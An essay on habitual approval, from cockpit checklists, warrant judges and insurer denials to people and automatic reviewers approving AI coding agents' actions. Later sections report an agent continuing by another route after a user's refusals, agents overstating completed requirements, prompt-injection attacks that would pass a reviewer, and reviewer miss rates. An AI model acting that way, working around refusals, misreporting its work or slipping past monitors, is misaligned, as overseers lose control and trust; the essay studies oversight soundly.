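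Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed recalled making this kind of mistake. In one of their examples, the flap lever is at zero, but the pilot sees it at five degrees because it has always been at five degrees at that point in the checklist. The pilot could describe his check honestly and in detail and still be wrong. Telling him to look would not help much, because he believes he has already looked.

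This pilot looks before he speaks, unlike one who answers by habit. He also responds fully, unlike one who has habituated, but he responds to what he expects. Berman could not reliably tell these causes apart, because he judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, and he and Dismukes did not discuss the deviations with the crews. Berman and Dismukes describe their psychological explanations as somewhat speculative.

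### How the observer may have affected the crews

Crews knew that Berman was watching. Most of the flights were part of a safety audit, and the crews on the others received a letter explaining the purpose of the study. Pilots who would normally recite a checklist may have read it instead, in which case his figures understate the problem. Captains flew 37 of the 60 flights themselves. This could be chance, but Dismukes and Berman suggest that some may have chosen to fly because they knew they would be observed.

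An observer can also prevent or cause errors. While observing, Berman had a duty to speak up about serious safety concerns and accounted for 11 of the 161 corrections. In Degani and Wiener's study, a pilot who took off with the wrong amount of fuel listed a passenger in the jumpseat among the distractions that had interrupted his checklist.

Berman also worked alone, so nobody could test whether a second observer would have recorded the same events. He found more checklist deviations in the aircraft he knew best, and he was sometimes taking notes when the crew was busiest. The figures are therefore better evidence of the kinds of failure that occur than of their exact frequency.

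### Crashes with different checklist failures

In August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after taking off from Detroit. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, which give the wings extra lift at low speed, and the system that should have warned them failed. According to Degani and Wiener, who drew on the official investigation, the captain never called for the taxi checklist, and the first officer, who was supposed to ask about it if the captain forgot, did not. The crew therefore skipped the checklist rather than answering "Flaps" without looking.

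Northwest crews usually completed the taxi checklist within two minutes of starting to taxi. The Flight 255 crew were busy with new weather information and runway data, and when they finished, the aircraft had already passed the places that normally reminded pilots to begin the checklist. The first officer performed some checklist items alone, including some that required the captain to act and reply, so at most he went through parts of the taxi checklist without the captain. Degani and Wiener's account mentions no reply about the flaps. The accident is evidence of a missed procedure and a breakdown in the division of work. Requiring a more informative reply would not have helped unless someone had started the exchange.

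A year later, the crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 did go through their checklist at Dallas-Fort Worth. The flight engineer read "Flaps", and the first officer answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light" for the lever position, the gauge reading and the slat light. The cockpit voice recorder showed that he answered in less than a second, which left little time to check all three. The flaps and slats were not extended, the aircraft's warning system also failed, and the aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff.

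The timing of the checklist made a careful answer harder. The crew thought they were fourth in line for takeoff and had begun to start the third engine, but within 15 seconds the controller cleared them onto the runway. "Flaps" was in the short part of the checklist after the engine start, so they were rushing when they reached their most critical item. Degani and Wiener wanted to avoid this kind of delay by putting critical items first.

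Crews can also run a checklist and miss an error because one answer covers too much. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurization control set to manual instead of automatic. Investigators found that the pilots had missed the setting during their preparations and on two checklists. The pilots then mistook the low cabin pressure warning for a different one and kept climbing until they passed out. All 121 people aboard died.

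*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) illustrates this risk with an imagined pilot facing an air panel with six switches and two rotary selectors. When his colleague says "Pressurization?", he looks at one selector and answers "Set". That selector is set, but the switches, which he didn't look at, may not be.

In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist. The count does not separate crews who skipped the checklist from crews who answered it wrongly, so we cannot tell from it how many accidents an attentive reply would have prevented.

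### Evidence that checklists help

Accident reports leave out most of the cases in which checklists worked, as they do with train alerters. In one case that Berman saw, a captain forgot to tune his navigation radio before briefing his colleague on the approach, and the crew discovered this when they reached the radios on the approach checklist. Over half of the errors in setting up aircraft systems during the 60 flights were caught, though the study does not report how many of these a checklist revealed.

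Degani and Wiener describe two experiments from the early 1980s that tested whether a better checklist reduces errors. Rouse and Rouse compared a paper checklist with a computer display that dimmed each item once it was done. People using the display made fewer errors and finished faster. In a later flight simulator experiment, Rouse, Rouse and Hammer used a display that also received information about the aircraft's systems. People using it again made fewer errors than with paper, but took longer.

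These experiments are evidence that the design of a checklist matters, but they do not measure the benefit of having one, because both groups used a checklist. The two NASA studies did not compare operations with and without a checklist either. US rules required airlines to have a procedure for checking the cockpit and crews to follow it, so researchers could not observe a normal airline operation without such a procedure.

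### Answers that require a look

Requiring a pilot to state a value makes it harder to answer without looking only if the pilot cannot predict the value. The Delta first officer gave two numbers and the state of a light, but he could have known the usual answer by heart. If a setting is correct on 99 flights out of 100, a pilot who always recites the correct value will be wrong only on the flight where the check matters. The amount of fuel or the air pressure for the altimeter changes more often, so a pilot who has not looked is more likely to give a number that his colleague recognizes as wrong. A permission prompt that accepts the same click for every command does not make it harder to approve a command without reading it.

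Even when a value changes, a pilot who has just set it can answer from memory. The pilot might remember entering 30.10 on the altimeter and repeat that number without noticing that the instrument shows 30.01. It is harder to answer without looking if the value appears only after the setting has taken effect. For the pressurization item, Dismukes and Berman suggest replacing "Checked" with the difference between the pressures inside and outside the cabin, such as "Differential 2.0". A pilot cannot know this number just by moving a switch, and a wrong reading could also reveal an equipment fault.

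Each answer should also cover only what a pilot can check in one look. At one airline, the "Hydraulics" item required pilots to check gauges on one panel and switches on another before answering "Checked and On", but some looked only at the switches. Dismukes and Berman recommend separate items or an answer that mentions both parts. But this makes the list longer, which encourages pilots to hurry or skip items.

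Pilots can answer a checklist item accurately and still miss an error if they do not compare the answer with what the flight needs. Degani and Wiener quote an incident report in which a crew calculated that their heavy aircraft needed a flap setting of five on a hot day. Both pilots acknowledged this, then set the flaps to one, as they usually did, and confirmed one on the checklist, which matched the lever. One of them realized the setting was wrong only when they were halfway down the runway. To catch the error during the checklist, the other pilot would have needed to compare the answer with the calculated setting, perhaps with that setting written beside the item.

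Pointing at an item or touching it can also help direct both pilots' eyes to the right place. Some electronic checklists sense the position of certain controls and mark those items as complete, so a wrong setting stays visible even if the pilot expects it to be right. But Dismukes and Berman warn that pilots may come to rely on the display and set up the cockpit less carefully. Only one of the 60 flights used an electronic checklist, so their study could not test whether the benefit outweighs that risk.

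## Records of institutions that approve routinely

Pilots, drivers and nurses answer prompts in the middle of other work, often within seconds. A judge deciding on a search warrant has a written request, usually has a law degree, and must refuse if the evidence is too weak. If judges also approve requests they have not examined, people can start rubber-stamping without a repeated buzzer or dialog box.

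### Search warrants in Utah

American police who want a search warrant must swear to the facts in a written statement called an affidavit. A judge then decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime in the place the police want to search. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest study of this process so far, analysed 33,465 applications, including resubmissions, that Utah police filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges decided them, and the system recorded to the second when the judge opened and decided each application.

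| Outcome | Applications | Median review time | Fastest tenth took no longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2 min 50 s | 57 s |
| Refused | 2,195 | 6 min 54 s | 2 min 33 s |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 6 min 32 s | 30 s |

Judges approved about 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually, excluding withdrawals. The 98% figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because officers may have added missing facts after a refusal, which would mean the review worked. The researchers could not obtain the text of refused applications, so they don't know whether officers added evidence or only changed the wording.

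The median affidavit had 979 words, which an average adult would need about four minutes to read. Judges told the researchers that they could safely skip standard phrases and the officer's account of his own qualifications. That left a median of 465 words of facts, or about two minutes' reading, so a judge could read the essential part of a typical application in the typical review time. But the 1,863 applications that judges approved within a minute, excluding resubmissions and blood tests for drunk driving, had almost as many words of facts (438). Their median review time was 43 seconds. A judge would have to read about 600 words a minute to finish in that time, and at that speed people can scan for particular words but understand much less.

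De Figueiredo and colleagues also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A few judges seem to have left applications open for hours, which weakens this evidence because such extreme values can hide a relationship. In a statistical model that accounted for other differences, every 600 extra words added about a minute.

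The researchers then read 40 of the applications approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock raid at night, for which the application gave nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts. Another took 39 seconds to approve a search of a phone. The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly, and the judge copied his entries into the warrant, which allowed police to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" without saying whose it was. The mistake was easy to see, though it probably did no harm.

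De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the affidavits they approved, but do not accuse every judge of rubber-stamping. Some judges approved nearly everything while others in the same district approved less than 80%, and the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. The researchers blame the conditions of the work more than the judges. According to KSL NewsRadio, the Utah Judiciary replied that the report contained some inaccuracies and had problems with its methods. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, thought the same shortcomings were likely in other states.

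### Strong applications or weak review

Judges would also approve nearly everything if police brought them only strong applications. Officers gain nothing from applications that judges will refuse, or from evidence that a court later throws out. In some Utah districts, prosecutors commonly check applications before judges see them. De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that this screening may explain much of the approval rate, but think hurried judges also miss some weak applications.

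As with permission prompts, the approval rate does not show how much each contributes, so the researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approved applications. They found several with little or no basis for a search. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would show. The researchers do not give an error rate, and a sample of approvals cannot show how many bad applications judges stopped.

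To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have legal experts rate a random sample of all applications, including the refused ones, without knowing what the judge decided or how long it took. If the experts found almost no inadequate applications, screening would explain the approval rate. If they found many, the share of those that judges had refused would be the catch rate. Giving the same applications to several judges would show how much the decision depends on which judge reads them. Researchers could also compare what the searches found. If hasty approval lets weak applications through, searches that judges approved within a minute should turn up the listed items less often than searches that judges approved slowly in investigations of similar crimes.

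The differences between judges in the same district are evidence against screening as a complete explanation, since colleagues who share shifts should receive applications of similar quality. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application until a more favorable judge came on duty. If they did this mainly with weak applications, the lenient judges approved nearly all of a weaker set, and the judges' standards differ more than their approval rates suggest.

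Electronic filing may have weakened the screening of warrant applications. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that the trouble of applying in person used to discourage police from seeking warrants without strong evidence. But electronic filing probably did not make judges hasty, because proceedings were already short in a 1985 study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues. Observers timed 84 warrant proceedings in person, and the median was 2 minutes 12 seconds.

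### Managers who reconfirm access

A judge authorizes each search once. Access reviews are closer to renewed authorization, because managers periodically reconfirm what each employee may do on the organization's computers. The reviews are meant to find permissions that people no longer need, such as those left over from an earlier job.

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people about reviewing access permissions for *To authorize or not authorize* (2014). The difficulties they identified included the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. They concluded that a reviewer needs to know who the user is, what the job involves, what the permissions allow and how the access rules have changed. A manager may know the first two well but not know what a permission with a name like "FIN_AP_07" lets someone do, however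 closely they read the name.

The researchers designed a display called AuthzMap to bring this information together and compared it with two existing kinds of display. LERSSE's *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, an announcement from the laboratory where they worked, reports that AuthzMap made reviews more efficient in most scenarios. Efficiency is an ambiguous benefit here, because a manager can also finish quickly by reconfirming every permission without reading it. The better measure is how many unneeded permissions people remove and how many necessary ones they remove by mistake.

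If managers withdraw few permissions, it could mean that they are careless or that few permissions need withdrawing. Organizations are unusually well placed to tell which, because they can use staff records to identify permissions that are out of date. If someone moved from accounts to marketing in March and can still approve payments in June, the manager should withdraw that permission at the next review. The share of these outdated permissions that managers withdraw would measure how often they catch errors in real work, without planted tests.

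Managers also have reasons to leave permissions alone. A manager who withdraws a permission that an employee needs will soon hear complaints, while an unneeded permission may cause no trouble for years. In related work, *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) describes people who decide on changes to access rules as "put on the spot" and biased towards either business or security interests, depending on their position. A manager whose team has a deadline will probably lean towards business.

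### Doctors who sign a computer's denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on doctors at the American health insurer Cigna who signed denials that a computer had prepared. In this case, routine approval meant refusing a patient's claim instead of granting a request. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, called PXDX, checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. It sent mismatches to the doctors, who, according to former employees, signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

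Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time, or about 3,000 every working day. Reviewing each of those claims for five minutes would have taken about five years of full-time work.

Cigna had built the process so that the doctors could sign without reviewing the patient's file, and it sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. Habituation cannot explain these signatures, because the doctors had no record in front of them that they could have stopped noticing. The speed also doesn't show that they had come to trust the software too much.

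Former executives said that an individually reviewed denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Those denials would not have been worth making if a doctor had to examine each one properly.

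Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. A former executive disputed this, saying that Cigna had been paying the claims before the system existed. Cigna also said it was "incorrect" to describe the system as letting doctors reject claims without examining them, but would not explain further. It added that these reviews came after treatment, so they decided who paid and did not deny anyone care. The Hospitalist describes a lawsuit in which two Cigna members accused the company of breaking California's rules on reviewing claims.

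None of this shows how many of the denials were wrong. Some were, including one for a $350 vitamin D test, which an outside reviewer found medically necessary seven months after the patient had it. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so the doctors would learn of mistakes in at most one denial in 20. ProPublica later reported that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about a fifth of refusals made before treatment, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. That success rate may not apply to PXDX, which handled claims after treatment, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

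### Four reasons to sign

Volume explains much more at Cigna than in Utah. In Utah's busiest district, police filed about 15 applications a day, usually to a single judge on duty. Spending ten minutes on each would take two and a half hours, compared with about 45 minutes at the median speed. That would be a burden for judges who must also make bail decisions, sign protective orders and answer requests at night, but it would be possible. If volume is a main cause, the Utah records should show the same judge reviewing applications faster, and approving more of them, on busy days than on quiet ones.

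A second cause is lack of information, which remains even when the reviewer has plenty of time. A judge considering a search warrant hears only from the police, because the target must not know about the request. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor in a raid on her home. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, the judge who signed the warrant had reportedly signed five such warrants within 12 minutes, and investigators later found that officers had lied in the application. A careful judge might have noticed that the application gave little reason to enter without knocking, but could not have known from reading it that other statements were false.

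Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to recognize a weak request. In Utah, the odds of approval were about 60% lower with judges who had law degrees than with those who did not, but this comparison is fragile because only about eight judges lacked one. The odds were also about 30% lower with former prosecutors than with other judges, although the researchers had expected former prosecutors to be more lenient. Former prosecutors may have learned what to look for by seeing warrants fail in court.

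Approving also carries almost no penalty. Judges rarely learn whether a search found anything. An older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states found that courts excluded physical evidence in only 0.69% of them, and the judge who approved the warrant might not hear about even those. Doctors who review claims for insurers get little more feedback from patients. PBS News Hour reports that American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Herley's argument about security advice applies here too, because careful review takes the reviewer's time, while mistakes harm someone else.

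Refusing, by contrast, has immediate drawbacks. A Utah judge who refuses must give a reason, while one who approves can send back a warrant that the software has mostly filled in. The officer may then return with a revised application, perhaps in the middle of the night, and will probably bring others in the months ahead. In a drunk-driving case, the suspect's blood alcohol falls during this exchange. Writing the reason could account for part of the four-minute difference between the median refusal and the median approval. Difficult applications could also account for it, because judges naturally spend longer on them and refuse them more often. Requiring a short reason for approvals too would help separate these explanations. If the extra writing makes refusals slow, the gap should narrow, and judges who had been approving to save time should refuse more often.

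## Studies of people approving the actions of AI agents

A developer deciding whether to approve an AI agent's next step often has only a line of code to consider, while a typical Utah judge had 465 words of facts to consider before approving a search.

### The contents of a permission prompt

In a coding agent, a model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The program around the model carries out the action, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. A session can run to hundreds of actions, and the program pauses before some of them to show the user a permission prompt. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six coding agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* and found that they pause at different points. For example, Claude Code's manual mode asks before changing a file in the user's project, while OpenAI's Codex does not.

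They also reproduce a prompt from Codex. The user had asked it to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex asked to run a single line of code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error message if it did not, replaced the word, and searched the file for the old and new words. One of the answers approved the command and told Codex to stop asking about that kind of edit. Choosing it to get through a one-word change would also have approved later edits to other files.

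The prompt shows the text of a command, which may reveal little about what the command does. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains. A command that builds a program can also run code from packages that the program depends on. If one of those packages is malicious, it could copy the user's login keys, and even a user who read the prompt closely would see only an ordinary build command.

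### One dangerous command in each session

In the largest test of such approvals, which Anthropic published in August 2026, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. The research vendor that hired them changed only the text of one prompt in each session, so the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

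The sample is large enough that chance alone would be unlikely to move the overall figure outside about 12% to 16%. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An approval could therefore raise the odds that an action was safe by at most about 20% early in a session, and by at most about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers would have added so little partly because they were less likely to catch the commands the automatic reviewer missed. They refused 5% of those 116 commands, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. A person who checks a machine's decisions may therefore add less than one would expect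 from their own catch rate.

The decline over a session is less certain than the overall catch rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the command at random. If the vendor did not, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also does not give the number of testers in each group, so the later catch rate could be based on a few refusals.

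Developers might look harder at a command that could delete six months of work if the code were their own. But they would also answer many more routine prompts than a tester does in one session, so the catch rate in real use could be higher or lower.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Participants who decided on each action individually approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the agent's authority. They therefore caught about 60%, and an approval could multiply the odds that an action was safe by up to 2.5.

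The catch rate was probably higher partly because each participant in this group faced seven overreaching actions. People catch more problems when problems are common, and somebody who has just refused one request has reason to examine the next. The day was also too short for participants to get used to 50 harmless prompts. The actions may have been easier to judge than shell commands, too. Because of these differences, comparing the two experiments cannot show how much of the gap comes from repetition.

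In another group, an automatic reviewer screened requests first. These participants approved 142 of the 308 overreaching actions they saw, or 46%. Screening therefore did not make people noticeably better at recognizing overreach, although it is meant to save their attention for difficult cases.

### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic's usage data show what developers decide when working on their own projects, but not how many of those decisions were right. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts, perhaps partly because a plan describes the proposed work in ordinary language. The gap could therefore reflect how well users understand what they are asked to approve, as well as how much attention they pay.

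The 97% approval rate counts only the prompts that users saw, so it leaves out work done with the permission checks off. Users can also write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some rules covered any command run through a programming language such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything without a prompt.

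These choices should have made the remaining prompts more worth reading, because the rules remove prompts for many commands that users would have approved anyway, and some of the people least willing to read prompts no longer see them. Users still approved 97% of the remaining prompts.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners directly. They interviewed 18 people who used coding agents, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions:

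- 48% said they read requests carefully;
- 34% said they skimmed them;
- 21% said they approved by default;
- 34% said they had become less careful over time.

One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Another thought having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

Three-quarters of the respondents also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it works only if people can recognize the risky requests. Someone who skims ordinary build commands and studies deletions would miss a deletion hidden inside a build.

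Surveys like this probably make people look more careful than they are. Seventy per cent of the respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. These were different people in different situations, and someone can pay attention and still misjudge a command, so the comparison does not prove that the respondents misjudged their own attention. But Salerno and colleagues did not observe anyone's decisions. Their volunteers, recruited through professional contacts and online communities, may also have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users.

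Self-reported understanding raises similar doubts. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Some interviewees understood an agent's visible output but not how it chose its actions or when it decided to ask. One remembered approving an action and then seeing the agent do something other than what they had expected.

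Even a careful refusal of one command may not stop an agent from pursuing the same result with another. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. After a while, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. Looking for another route is often useful, though, since an agent that is not allowed to read a password file might be able to finish the task without the password.

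### The automatic reviewer's own mistakes

Anthropic's automatic reviewer is not subject to fatigue, and its block rate in the experiment did not fall as sessions got longer. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the action again, reasoning step by step. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The agent can read files and edit them within the project without review.

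Anthropic has published several measurements of the reviewer's accuracy, some from different versions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | Missed 11% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere | Missed 5.7% |
| 10,000 actions from ordinary work by Anthropic's employees | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |

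The 52 real actions are probably the most realistic test of danger, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might have been harder for the reviewer too. Some cases were included because a person caught them, so the same set can't be used to calculate a fair human catch rate.

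In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which the user never mentioned. A user who reads the approval prompt has an advantage over the reviewer, because they know, or can decide, what they meant.

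If the 17% miss rate and the 0.4% false-alarm rate both held in everyday use, passing the reviewer would multiply the odds that an action was safe by about six. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would still block about five safe actions for every dangerous one. These false alarms do less harm than ones shown to a person, because the agent usually tries another approach without interrupting anyone.

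Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate across two sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never had access to one of the sets, so the improvement cannot come entirely from tuning the reviewer to known attacks. The attacks were designed to find the reviewer's weaknesses, so the 7% does not predict how much it would miss in normal use.

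Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with the reviewer. But Anthropic's latest models resisted more than 99.9% of attacks even without it, so this result shows almost nothing about how much the reviewer adds. The results for Codex are more informative about automatic review in general. With OpenAI's own reviewer, 5.8% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 19% when the model had full access.

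Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He described an attack in which the instructions for running a project's tests tell the agent to first download some files with a package that secretly steals data. He could not see how any version of the reviewer would stop it. The command would fit the user's request and look harmless, both to the reviewer and to a person answering a permission prompt.

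The automatic reviewer also did better in Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. But users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have chosen manual approval more often, since Anthropic had advised against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with the reviewer. The percentages could also be misleading if harmless sessions were more likely to be flagged in one mode than in the other.

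Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. This would make sense if users are much more careful with a live customer database than the testers were with somebody else's code. The experiment did not measure how well people review changes in that situation.

### Confident approval of faulty code

Users also have to decide whether to accept an agent's finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded in detail how 36 people did this. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, which wrote a function that the participant could inspect, test and change. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered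 only basic functionality.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they succeeded, so asking users how sure they are would be a poor way to identify bad approvals.

Most participants did more than run the compulsory checks. By tracing their actions, Dissanayake and colleagues could see how far each attempt got:

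| How far the participant got | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Only the six attempts in the first row look like simple inattention. In the last three rows, 14 attempts failed even though participants were examining the substance of the code. The 23 general checks are harder to classify, because someone who asks the agent to "check the code" may be trying to save effort or may not know what else to test.

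One task shows why a general check may not help. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The program could still run without an error and give the right total for a cancelled charge. The participant could expose the defect by testing only by entering a charge and an equal refund, then noticing that the total was not zero. To think of that test, the participant needed an idea of what could be wrong, and a more noticeable warning would not supply one.

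Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the improvement with skill also suggests that many of the failures were due to a lack of understanding. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent fixing the code, so it does not prove that more time would have helped those who missed the defect. Participants who resolved a defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% compared with 43%), and may have been reading or thinking. Software that measured oversight by counting keystrokes could therefore misclassify careful reviewers as idle. The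 eye-tracking and heart-rate measurements did not reliably identify successful reviewers either.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their code had done. In the second round they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first. The share who did extra checks stayed at about 91%, but participants became better at recognizing the defects. Some of the improvement could have come from practice and from learning that code can pass the checks and still be wrong. Developers seldom get such prompt feedback on their approvals, so they have less chance to learn from their mistakes.

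A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved only one of 11 (9%). If people respond to permission prompts in the same way, a single harmless request could undo the effect of a recent failure.

The evidence for that is thin, however. Only six people contributed the 11 cases, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure. If the extra care had worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level instead of falling to 9%. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but the six people could easily have differed from the others in some other way.

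### A faster display that caught no more errors

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington tried to make an agent's work easier to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes their three studies, each with 12 people, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, completed tasks in a web browser, and a long list of its steps and screenshots showed what it had done.

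In the first study, participants used the existing display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one. Only half of the affected participants noticed, and none of them got the correct total.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed from one summary to the next, and eight of the 12 people had taken part in the first study, so this is weak evidence for the list. Participants' explanations are more useful. Many who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process looked reasonable. They had paid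 attention to the sequence of steps, but an agent can carry out a step badly even when the sequence is sensible.

For the third study, the researchers added the list to the full record and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged answers with both the old display and the new one. When they correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old. Their overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old, a difference of only two answers out of 48.

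This small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, but also rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. Their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 with the old display to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, the effects on both accuracy and confidence are uncertain.

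Green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers added the marks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a check mark. A reviewer could examine every item and still be relying on the agent's judgement of its own work. The list can direct attention to the right place, but a check mark is evidence only if something other than the agent has confirmed it.

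Displays can also draw attention away from what a person needs to check. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people supervised a browser agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked in the seller's favor. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of these traps, but participants often concentrated on the agent's actions and overlooked the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, often missing actions as they did so, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Tesla's reminders caused a similar problem when they drew drivers' eyes from the road to the display.

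### Files lost without a prompt

Laboratory studies control what people see, but participants don't suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or being able to do so. They identified problems with user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision. Six reports involved both problems.

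In most of the 105 cases, then, there was no individual approval to examine. Users may have turned off the prompts because answering hundreds of them was tiring, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, or because they trusted the agent. The reports do not show how common either reason was. They also have no separate category for people who could have understood a prompt but clicked without reading it. Such people might not remember doing this or want to admit it in public, so the reports cannot show how often habituation leads to lost files.

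The categories also depend on judgement. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. Most reports came from pages where users describe software faults, so cases where users blamed the software may be overrepresented.

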